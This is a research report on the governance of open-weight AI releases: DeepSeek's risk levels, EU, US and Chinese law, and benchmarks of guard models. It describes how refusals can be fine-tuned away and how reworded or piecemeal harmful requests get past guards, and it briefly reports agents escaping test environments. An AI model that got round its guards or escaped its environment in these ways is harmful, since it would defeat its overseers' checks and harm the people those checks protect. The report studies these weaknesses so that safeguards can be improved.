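If the red line for manipulation is a risk of 80 and the remaining risk is 60, the margin is 20, and DeepSeek might well judge that sufficient. If the remaining risk is 78, the margin is only 2, which would be hard to defend because such estimates are imprecise. In that case DeepSeek could keep the weights private. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, it could also pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. If further training cut the manipulation score from 57 to 50, manipulation would drop to L2, and the model would need the committee's approval but no longer the documented margin.

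How much protection the method offers depends on two details. First, the remaining risk has to include what people can do with the weights after fine-tuning them. Tests without filters show how the published model behaves, but an attacker may first remove its refusals, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss. Second, the leading hosted model's score depends on which models count. Some developers restrict their most dangerous models to approved customers. If DeepSeek compared its model with those, fewer models would reach L3 than if it used only models that anyone can buy access to.

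### Who can say no at DeepSeek

DeepSeek cannot publish weights at L2 or L3 without approval from its ethics committee. Liu reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputies, who come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek keeps its safety evaluation teams organisationally independent of the teams that manage releases, so the people under pressure to meet a launch date do not evaluate the model's safety.

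DeepSeek's committee is a stronger internal check than Z.ai had for GLM-5.3, but most of its members work for the company that profits from the release. OpenAI's outside reviewers could not veto gpt-oss's release, but they saw the tests and commented on them before publication. DeepSeek's policy lets the committee decide whether outsiders take part. Liu doubts that AI companies will always follow their own rules, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

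DeepSeek says that each future model card will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to release the model. That would be a real change in China, where most developers disclose very little. The news site Actualno cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. But ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full margin analyses, so a company choosing a model at L3 may learn that a margin exists without learning its size or which experts thought it sufficient.

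### How the baseline rises

OpenAI and DeepSeek both compare a new model with those people can already download. This makes sense for a single release, but over a series of releases, each model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

Suppose every developer may publish a model that is at most d points more dangerous than the strongest open-weight model. If that model is at c, the next can be at c + d, and after n releases a model can be at c + nd. However small d is, the series can eventually pass any fixed limit, even if every developer follows the rule.

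The ExploitBench scores of four open-weight models from 2026 show how quickly this could happen.

| Model | Weights released | Score | Increase over the previous model | Who tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | – | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Summer | 32% | 8 points | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | 22 points | Z.ai |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 74.7% | 20 points | Moonshot |

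A rule that allowed an increase of up to 25 points would have let all of these releases through. The same rule would have stopped Moonshot from going straight from the level of GLM-5.2 to that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an increase of about 51 points, even though attackers end up with the same model either way. None of these companies applied such a rule, and the individual steps are uncertain because the testers used different set-ups. But the total rise took only about five months, and a developer that looked only at its own step could honestly have called it moderate.

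The least cautious developer also has the most influence on a baseline of this kind. If one company publishes a dangerous model without testing it, the others can cite that model when they assess their own. In the hypothetical case above, if a competitor published an open-weight model with a cyber score of 62, DeepSeek's model, at 60, would fall from L2 to L1 without any change to its weights. It would then no longer need a red-line analysis or the committee's approval in that area. A new hosted model with a manipulation score of 60 would move DeepSeek's model from L3 to L2.

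A fixed limit avoids this problem. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so later open-weight models do not make a new one look harmless. Özcan and colleagues' complaint that OpenAI used a moving target therefore applies much less to this main threshold than to OpenAI's comparison with existing open-weight models. DeepSeek's red lines could also serve as a fixed limit, but its policy requires a red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model could be just as unacceptable by the company's own standard and still go through the standard procedure. DeepSeek could prevent this by checking every model against the red lines.

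### Does holding back still prevent harm?

Developers can reply with the marginal risk argument that, if criminals can already download a model that writes working exploits, withholding an equally capable one prevents little harm and leaves defenders with fewer options. On this view, a fixed capability limit makes sense only until the first open-weight model exceeds it. After that, companies that kept to the limit would be at a disadvantage to the less careful company that released the model and kept its users.

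The reply is strongest when the two models are interchangeable for an attacker, which equal scores do not guarantee. TeamT5, for example, believed that Kimi K3 was too expensive for hackers to run. A new model with the same hacking ability that fitted on a gaming graphics card would therefore add considerable risk. It could still count as L2 or even L1 by DeepSeek's method, because the levels compare ability. Developers would estimate the added risk better if they also considered how many more people could use that ability after the release.

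The number of other companies that already offer the ability also matters. The first company to reach a dangerous level can delay its spread by keeping the weights private, and even a few months give defenders time to repair some of their systems, but the tenth can delay almost nothing. This supports DeepSeek's choice to be strictest at the frontier. But companies rarely know how close their competitors are, and each has a commercial reason to assume that someone else is about to publish. Transformer warned of this after the release of V3.2, when it suggested that untested Chinese models would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners too, since a company might ask "why not release another?" if dangerous models will exist anyway.

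Both comparisons are therefore worth making. Comparing a model with existing ones estimates how much its release adds, while comparing it with a fixed limit shows how much all releases have added together. If a model passes the limit but adds little, withholding it may do no good, and it is more useful to warn defenders and help them repair their systems before the next advance. A developer that makes only the first comparison would not know that the model had passed the limit.

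## What do laws and public commitments require of those who release or modify open weights?

Developers such as DeepSeek wrote their own release conditions and can change them. Laws are harder to change, but most apply only partly to open-weight models. The European Union exempts open models from some requirements. California's law applies only above a training compute threshold that probably no open-weight model has reached, and China regulates AI services more strictly than downloadable models.

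### What the EU waives for open models

The EU's AI Act places its duties for models on the provider, the person or company that develops a model and offers it in the EU, even from abroad. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if it can generate language or turn text into images and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

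Every provider of such a model has four basic duties, as Arab 48 summarises them:

1. It prepares technical documentation.
2. It tells companies that build on the model what the model can and cannot do.
3. It has a policy for respecting copyright.
4. It publishes a summary of the training content.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from only the first two of the four duties. The exemption is based on the idea that open models are already transparent, though published weights do not show which tests the developer ran or which failures it found. The exempt models often have little documentation to begin with.

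The trade publication PPC Land reports that a downloadable model qualifies for the exemption only if its licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it without commercial restrictions. A developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use under a second licence, or if it collects personal data in return for access and uses that data for anything other than security.

On these terms, gpt-oss, Inkling and DeepSeek's models probably qualify. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 probably do not, because their licences protect revenue by requiring some or all hosting companies to sign a commercial agreement. Moonshot, Meta and Mistral would then have to provide the full documentation, which could give their users better information.

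The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the cut-off, so it does not get the extra time.

### Why the waiver ends at systemic risk

The exemption ends if a model presents systemic risk, which roughly means that it is capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Open release does not preserve the exemption because published weights do not show whether the developer looked for dangerous abilities or reduced them. The Act's recitals add that corrective measures may be harder to carry out after an open release.

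The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, says that outside experts must also test very capable models and that developers must monitor them once they are on the market.

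The monitoring duty is much easier to meet for hosted models than for downloaded ones. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges this difficulty. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages open-weight developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

Whether a model crosses the 10^25 line depends on an estimate. The European Commission (2025) gives two methods, one based on the model's architecture and one on the hardware. In simplified form, they are:

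training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × word fragments of training text

training compute ≈ processor-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

By the first method, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 104 billion active parameters, would reach 10^25 operations after training on about 16 trillion word fragments, a plausible amount for a large model. Qwen4-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, would need about 560 trillion. The presumption therefore tends to apply to models that need a cluster to run and not to those that fit on a gaming graphics card, even though far more people can misuse the smaller ones.

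The second method works for gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI disclosed that training took 2.1 million hours on H100 processors. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. Assuming OpenAI achieved 40% of that rate, training used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Even at 100%, it would have used fewer than 10^25. EU law therefore probably did not require OpenAI's tampering tests.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

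Most companies that fine-tune a model take on none of these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the change uses more than one-third as much compute as training the original model did.

For gpt-oss-120b, one-third of the original training compute is about 10^24 operations, or 700,000 hours on an H100. A law firm that fine-tuned the model on eight H100s for a week would use 1,344 hours, or 0.06% of the original training compute. It would have to run all eight processors continuously for ten years to reach the threshold.

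The law firm Freshfields explains that a fixed threshold applies if the modifier does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it. The threshold is one-third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and one-third of 10^23 for any other. On the same hardware assumptions, the lower threshold is about 23,000 H100 hours, or four months on eight processors. Someone modifying a mid-sized model with undisclosed training compute could thus become a provider after using a thirtieth of the compute allowed for gpt-oss. Developers could prevent this problem by stating the training compute in the model card.

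A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own change. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these as documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the added training data. But if the original model presents systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

This test is simple to apply, but compute is a poor measure of how a change affects safety. Removing refusals takes far less than one-third of a general-purpose model's training compute, and so does training hazardous biology knowledge back into a filtered model, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

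The Commission may have some room to treat such cases differently. Freshfields says the underlying question is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) calls the compute threshold an "indicative criterion". A modifier who restored dangerous knowledge with little compute might therefore still count as a provider. But the Commission promises in its FAQ that most fine-tuning will not make the modifier a provider, and a company that relied on that promise would have a good defence.

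Several companies can also modify a model in turn without any of them reaching the threshold. If five companies each add training equal to 20% of the original, together they add as much as the original training, but on a plain reading none of them becomes a provider.

Orrick reports that the threshold does not apply to a model's original developer, and that the developer's later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, so in the EU the two may count as one model. If so, Z.ai's duties for GLM-5.2 extend to GLM-5.3, however little computing the update took.

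### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

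A recall could stop a developer from offering weights in the EU but would not remove existing copies. Open weights make evaluation easier, however, because the Commission's AI Office could download a model and test it even if the developer refused to cooperate.

So far the AI Office has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

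The second set may well include open-weight developers, because the exemption does not cover the training summary. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies received requests too, but the Commission has not published the names. A request does not mean that a company broke the law.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments, but those incidents involved closed models. Virkkunen said that the Commission always starts by requesting information and that it could also open investigations. There is no public case of a fine, restriction or recall against a developer over its open weights.

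### What American law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to disclose safety risks, but only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which Chae and colleagues note is ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

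Few open-weight models, if any, reach California's compute threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports, citing Epoch AI, that the largest training runs of released Chinese models had used about 2 × 10^25 operations as of October 2026, which is twice the EU's threshold but a fifth of California's. Among American models, gpt-oss is far below California's threshold. Muse Spark Open, with 42 billion active parameters, would need to be trained on roughly 400 trillion word fragments to reach it, by the Commission's first method of estimating compute.

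California's law can still apply to large American companies because of their closed models. OpenAI and Google could therefore have to publish a framework for their most advanced systems but have no comparable duty for gpt-oss or Gemma. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's approach, so it does little to change this.

Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no enforceable federal framework specifically governed the development or release of open-weight models. The government's risk management guidelines can apply to these models but are voluntary. CAISI, a federal body, has tested several Chinese open-weight models and does not need the developer's agreement once the weights are public. However, this testing gives it no power to delay a release.

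### How China treats services and weights

China's main rules for generative AI date from 2023 and apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China, whether the models are open or closed. Özcan and colleagues note that the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and put less emphasis on testing for unexpected abilities. A company that runs Qwen as a public chatbot in Shanghai must follow them, but a company in Brazil that downloads the same weights for its own staff does not have to. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached version 3.0 in September 2026, is guidance and does not change these obligations.

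The first Chinese rules aimed at the weights themselves come from trade policy. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. Some could not be exported at all and others would need a licence, according to the law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

The proposed ban covers AI-driven tools that write and disguise malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. The licence requirement covers weights, source code and architecture if a model meets any one of three conditions:

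- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain respects.

The second condition matters most for now. In October, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro and MiniMax M4 also exceed that threshold. A developer could avoid the condition by making a model slightly smaller, but the third condition might still apply. The draft does not name a ranking body, and the possible measures include performance, usage, training efficiency and safety, so a model could need a licence because it is among the ten safest in the world.

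Despite these broad conditions, the draft is lenient towards open releases. Technology that is already public falls outside the controls. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry plans automatic licences for new releases, which would let a company export as soon as it registers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes two rounds of approval for an ordinary licence, which take up to 30 and 15 working days.

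The automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not for banned ones. A developer that published weights covered by the ban on attack tools would break the rule at the moment of release. The draft can deter such a release but cannot undo it, because the published copies would then be in the public domain.

China's plan also favours hosted access. A Chinese company could let foreign customers use a restricted model through an API without a licence, but putting the model on servers abroad would count as an export. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that servers the Chinese company owns could qualify for an automatic licence. None of these terms sets a standard for safety testing. In July 2026, some analysts had expected stricter limits. Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen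 (2026) that China might come to see the most capable models as too dangerous to release, "especially in open form". The ban on attack tools is a partial step towards such limits, but the treatment of open releases is not.

The draft had not become law by late November. The ministries accepted comments until 15 November. Ding and Anderson still called it a proposal on 17 November, as did Akin on 20 November. An article by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer dated 3 December also calls it a consultation draft, but the text may be older.

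One part has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it to a foreign user. ChinaTalk notes that the form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which may refer to open releases, and that exporters have to judge for themselves whether to report them. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, an account run by the state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences.

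### What companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define in it which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the intolerable level.

Seven of the sixteen original signatories publish well-known open-weight families: Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Z.ai (then called Zhipu). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the sixteen. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published frameworks by the deadline, and Z.ai published its framework 21 months late. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, with no further testing of capabilities.

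A framework also needs to affect releases. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta published the Llama 4 weights without a public assessment against its own framework. The framework does not commit Meta to disclosing an assessment, and Meta may have carried one out privately. DeepSeek never made the Seoul promise, but its new policy commits it to explaining each release decision in the model card, which is more disclosure than Meta promised.

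The EU's code of practice has more legal weight, although signing it is voluntary too. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. Following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Arab 48 names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reports, so it has to show compliance by other means. The major Chinese developers were missing from the first list of signatories in August 2025.

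### Who has which duty

According to PPC Land, a company that only builds a product on a model becomes responsible for the finished system, while the original developer normally keeps the duties for the model. But if the developer has expressly excluded the EU market, a company that puts the model into a product for EU customers can inherit the model duties too. Companies should therefore check for such an exclusion before choosing a model.

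The duties for a finished system depend on its use, so a hospital's diagnostic tool faces far more than a program that drafts marketing emails. If a small change weakens a model's refusals, a low-risk product built on that model may reach customers without anyone being legally required to test for the problem. The law also doesn't require anyone to monitor what private users do with their copies. The table lists the main duties in the EU unless it names another place.

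| Duty | Original developer | Modifier | Company deploying the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document the model and inform those who build on it | Yes, unless the open-source exemption applies | Only above one-third of the original compute, and only for its own change | No |
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | Yes, even for open models | Same limits | No |
| Test for systemic risk, reduce it and report serious incidents | Yes, normally above 10^25 operations | Yes, if it crosses the one-third line on a model with systemic risk | No |
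| Make sure the finished product follows the rules | Only for its own products | Only for its own products | Yes, depending on the use |
| Disclose the risks of frontier models (California) | Above 10^26 operations, which probably excludes current open weights | Only if the model passes the same threshold | No |
| Follow the rules for public AI services (China) | If it runs such a service | If it runs such a service | Yes, if it serves the public in mainland China |
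| Register exports of listed technology (China) | Yes, since 16 October 2026 | If it exports such technology from China | Only if it exports such technology itself |
| Check whether a small change has weakened the refusals | No | No | Only if the rules for its product require it |
| Monitor private use of downloaded copies | No practical means, even where monitoring is a duty | No | No |
| Retrieve or correct copies that others hold | No practical means, even after a recall | No | No |

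## How well do the guard models that a downstream developer can add work?

A guard model can add the input and output filters that a downloaded model lacks, and a company can use one developer's guard with another developer's language model. The better open-weight guards catch most obviously harmful requests but do worse on the harmful requests that a language model would answer. Because harmful requests are rare in most products, even an accurate guard can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

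### How a guard reaches a decision

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe how Mistral's guard of that name turns every check into a yes-or-no question. If someone asked a hospital's chatbot for ransomware, the check would run as follows:

1. The hospital's software sends the guard the request, an instruction on how strict to be, and a question such as "Does this text ask for help with a cyberattack?"
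2. The guard calculates one number for "yes" and one for "no", which express how strongly it favours each answer.
3. The software converts the two numbers into a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the software blocks the request.

The formula for the score is:

score = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If "yes" gets 2 and "no" gets 0, the score is about 0.88 and the software blocks the request. With a threshold of 0.9, the same request would go through. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text but also more harmless text. The hospital can run the same check on the chatbot's answer before the user sees it.

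Other guards return a label instead of a score. Llama Guard 4 labels text "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the kinds of harm in unsafe text. NVIDIA's newest guard can also name the kind of harm, and it labels the request and the answer separately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before giving a label, which takes longer.

### Fixed lists and written policies

Some guards look for a fixed list of harms that their developer chose. OVHcloud's *Safety first*, a guide to Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, lists categories such as violence, self-harm, personal data, copyright violation, and false information about governments and public figures. A company can use such a guard immediately, but the list may not suit its product. Calvi and colleagues point out that text suitable for a cybersecurity research tool could be very harmful on a mental health platform, yet most guards would label it the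 same way on both.

Other guards apply a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language and can change without retraining. In NVIDIA's example, its guard would flag a question about supplements for lowering cholesterol under the default policy but allow it under a custom policy that permits general health advice. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so a company that installs it has to do the work of deciding what it should block.

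The table draws on Calvi and colleagues, the safety benchmark *TRACE* (2026), and four model pages: NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) and Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*.

| Guard | Developer | Parameters | Languages | Media | Policy | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12 billion | Several | Text and images | Fixed list | Meta's own |
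| ShieldGemma | Google | 2, 9 or 27 billion; 4 billion for the image version | – | Text, or images in ShieldGemma 2 | Disputed | Gemma terms |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8 billion | English | Text | Built-in or operator's | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | 4 billion | 12 | Text and images | Built-in or operator's | OpenMDW 1.1 and Gemma terms |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | Several | Text | Fixed list | Apache 2.0 |
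| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 20 or 120 billion | Several | Text | Operator's | Apache 2.0 |
| Shieldstral 1.0 | Mistral | 3.8 billion | 12 | Text and images | Operator's | Apache 2.0 |

ShieldGemma's policy type is disputed because Calvi and colleagues count it among the guards that an operator can adapt, while *TRACE* does not.

None of the 11 guards that Calvi and colleagues compared comes from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or MiniMax. One of these companies may have a lesser-known guard, but a company that builds on Moonshot's Kimi or Z.ai's GLM will probably have to use another organisation's. Specialised guards are also available. Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* mentions a suicide prevention guard from the Canadian institute Mila. A mental health service might run it alongside a general guard.

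### What developers report about their own guards

Developers usually summarise a guard's accuracy in an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are really harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the guard flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* reports averages from Mistral's own text tests. Shieldstral and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard tied at 84.9%, ahead of Qwen3Guard at 84.0%, Nemotron 3.5 at 83.3%, Llama Guard 4 at 69.1% and ShieldGemma at 54.7%. On policies that differed from Shieldstral's training categories, gpt-oss-safeguard led with 94.1% to Shieldstral's 91.3%.

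Mistral chose the tests and the settings, so the small differences among the top scores mean little. The averages also hide large differences between tests. ShieldGemma scored 78.6% on a moderation test from OpenAI but 46.0% on WildGuardTest, another test of requests. A company would learn more from the test closest to its own product than from the average.

Guards with nearly the same F1 score can also differ greatly in how often they flag harmless text. *Exstill* (2026) compares a new guard, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Their F1 scores were within about one point, but in a test of over-flagging the new guard flagged 9.8% of the prompts, less than half Qwen3Guard's rate. This, too, is a comparison by a developer that favours the developer's own product.

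NVIDIA publishes false-alarm rates for Nemotron 3.5 on three sets of image questions that the company assumes are all harmless. The guard wrongly flagged 0.1% of questions about diagrams, 3% of exam questions and 6% of questions about documents. The 6% rate would matter to a hospital whose staff upload documents all day.

### What outside tests found

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four open guards on six public datasets of about 200 items each, half of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of its misses were harms it was not built to catch. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), from a rival developer, reports similar results for other Meta and NVIDIA guards. On its set of ordinary, undisguised text, Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of harmful items with a 7% false-alarm rate, and an older 8-billion-parameter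 Nemotron guard missed 26% with a 4% false-alarm rate.

Hu also tested ordinary chat models as guards, an option that might tempt a company already running a chat model. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. Each of the four guards raised fewer false alarms than the chat models did on average. The tests used short English texts and older guards, so the results can't be used to rank the newest guards.

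These miss rates count every harmful request equally, but a guard adds protection only when it catches a request that the language model would answer. Karne (2026) measured this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. He took 647 harmful requests from three public datasets, wrote versions that varied in how openly they stated their aim, and recorded which ones Google's Gemma-4-31B answered. He then set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from real chats.

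The four guards caught between 74% and 89% of the requests that stated their aim plainly. The table shows the guards' catch rates for the versions that stated it least plainly.

| Guard | Requests the model refused | Requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 63% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 55% | 26% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |

The guards and the language model both rely partly on how harmful a request sounds, so a request that gets past the model's refusals is also more likely to get past the guard. Karne found the same pattern with a second language model, Qwen3-32B. If a company adds Llama Guard 3, the guard might block many harmful requests but add little protection, because the model would have refused most of them anyway.

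Better training can fix much of this. When Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on reworded harmful and harmless requests, its catch rate on requests that the model answered rose from 24% to 89%. The guard also improved on datasets it had not seen. Few companies have the data or staff to do this training themselves, but guard developers could.

### Why most blocked requests may be harmless

A test in which half the items are harmful says little about a live product, where almost everyone asks for something ordinary. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guard catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

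- Of the 1,000 harmful requests, it stops 900 and misses 100.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it blocks 9,990.

The guard therefore blocks 10,890 requests, and only 900 of them, about 8%, are harmful. In general, if h is the harmful share of requests, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate:

share of correct blocks = h × c / (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

The same guard's blocks would be correct much more often, about 48% of the time, on a service where 1% of requests were harmful. A company therefore cannot copy another company's threshold and expect the same result. It also should not treat one flag as proof of bad intent, because at the lower rate of harmful requests discussed earlier, it would wrongly accuse about 11 users for every one it caught.

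The company could add a second guard and block a request if either guard flags it, which catches more harm, or only if both do, which blocks fewer harmless users. The table assumes that the second guard is as accurate as the first, except in the last row. In that row, the two guards tend to make the same mistakes, so the second confirms 95% of the first guard's correct flags and 20% of its wrong ones.

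| Set-up | Harmful requests stopped | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Block if either guard flags, independent errors | 990 | 10 | 19,880 | 5% |
| Block only if both flag, independent errors | 810 | 190 | 100 | 89% |
| Block only if both flag, overlapping errors | 855 | 145 | 1,998 | 30% |

The rows that assume independent errors are too optimistic. Karne found that 15 of 21 pairs of monitors missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. He also looked at 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a milder one. The best single guard missed 153 of these. Adding a second monitor and blocking on either flag cut this to 108, but raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%. With its threshold adjusted to give the same 1.8% rate, the first guard alone missed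 116, so the second monitor caught only 8 more.

The processing time a second check adds depends on how many requests reach it. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports a median delay of about 21 milliseconds for the smallest Llama Guard 3, 63 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 243 for the older Nemotron guard. If the first guard takes 63 milliseconds per request, checking 1,000,000 requests one at a time takes 17.5 hours. A slower reasoning model that takes two seconds per request would add about 6 hours if it checked only the 10,890 flagged requests, and about 556 hours if it checked all of them. Checking only the flagged requests would raise the average delay from 63 to about 85 milliseconds, although users whose requests were flagged would wait more than two seconds.

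Human reviewers could replace the second guard. Hu found that sending a reviewer the half of the items that Gemma-2-9B was least confident about lowered the error rate on the rest from 17.3% to 8.4%. For the service above, that would mean 500,000 reviews, so a company would have to limit review to flagged requests or a small sample.

The right balance also depends on how bad each error is. Hu proposes a simple measure of cost:

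cost = (1 − h) × false-alarm rate + h × λ × miss rate

Let λ be how many times worse it is to miss a harmful request than to block a harmless one. OLMo-2-7B had a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and a miss rate of 54.1%, while Gemma-2-9B's rates were 27.2% and 7.5%. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, Gemma is the better choice only when λ exceeds about 373. A value that high could be reasonable for a request about a biological weapon, but not for a rude joke.

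### Other languages and long conversations

Guards often do worse outside English, by varying amounts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports how guards performed on 4,417 English attack prompts and their Russian translations. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 71% of the English prompts and 60% of the Russian ones, while Llama Guard 4 caught 66% and 53%. The older Nemotron guard did slightly better in Russian, catching 87% compared with 85% in English.

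Languages with less training data are a bigger concern. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 97.26% in English, but that such results did not carry over to African languages. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found smaller effects when it tested general-purpose models as guards for AI agents. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, showed no shift in any group of languages. The small models' catch rates fell by about one percentage point on average in every group, but a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model changed about 11% of its verdicts in Swahili and Amharic. A company with customers in Kenya therefore could not use an average to predict how a small guard would treat them.

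There is less evidence on long conversations, since Hu and Karne both tested short texts. Mistral trained Shieldstral on texts of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments) and warns that very long documents can make it less reliable. A company can instead check each message separately, but false alarms then add up. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one message in about 18% of harmless conversations with 20 messages, and in about 39% of those with 50.

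A guard that checks messages one by one can also miss harm spread across a conversation. For example, someone could ask for the parts of a dangerous procedure in separate questions that each look innocent. To catch this, the guard would need to read the whole conversation, which takes more computation and may exceed the length it handles well.

### Agents' tool calls

Agents are harder to guard because they can do harm through actions as well as words. They act through tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as to send an email or delete a file. *AgentTrust* (2026) explains that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text, not on the command being irreversible.

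In *RAIL Guard* (2026), GPT-5.3 produced unsafe text less often than GPT-5.2 (failing 9.4% of content checks against 17.0%) but carried out unsafe tool calls more often (in 16.8% of cases against 8.0%). For three of the four models tested, the safety of the text was a poor predictor of the safety of the calls. The exception was Claude, which tended not to make a call when it had refused in words. All four models are closed, but nothing suggests that open-weight agents would be easier to judge from their text alone.

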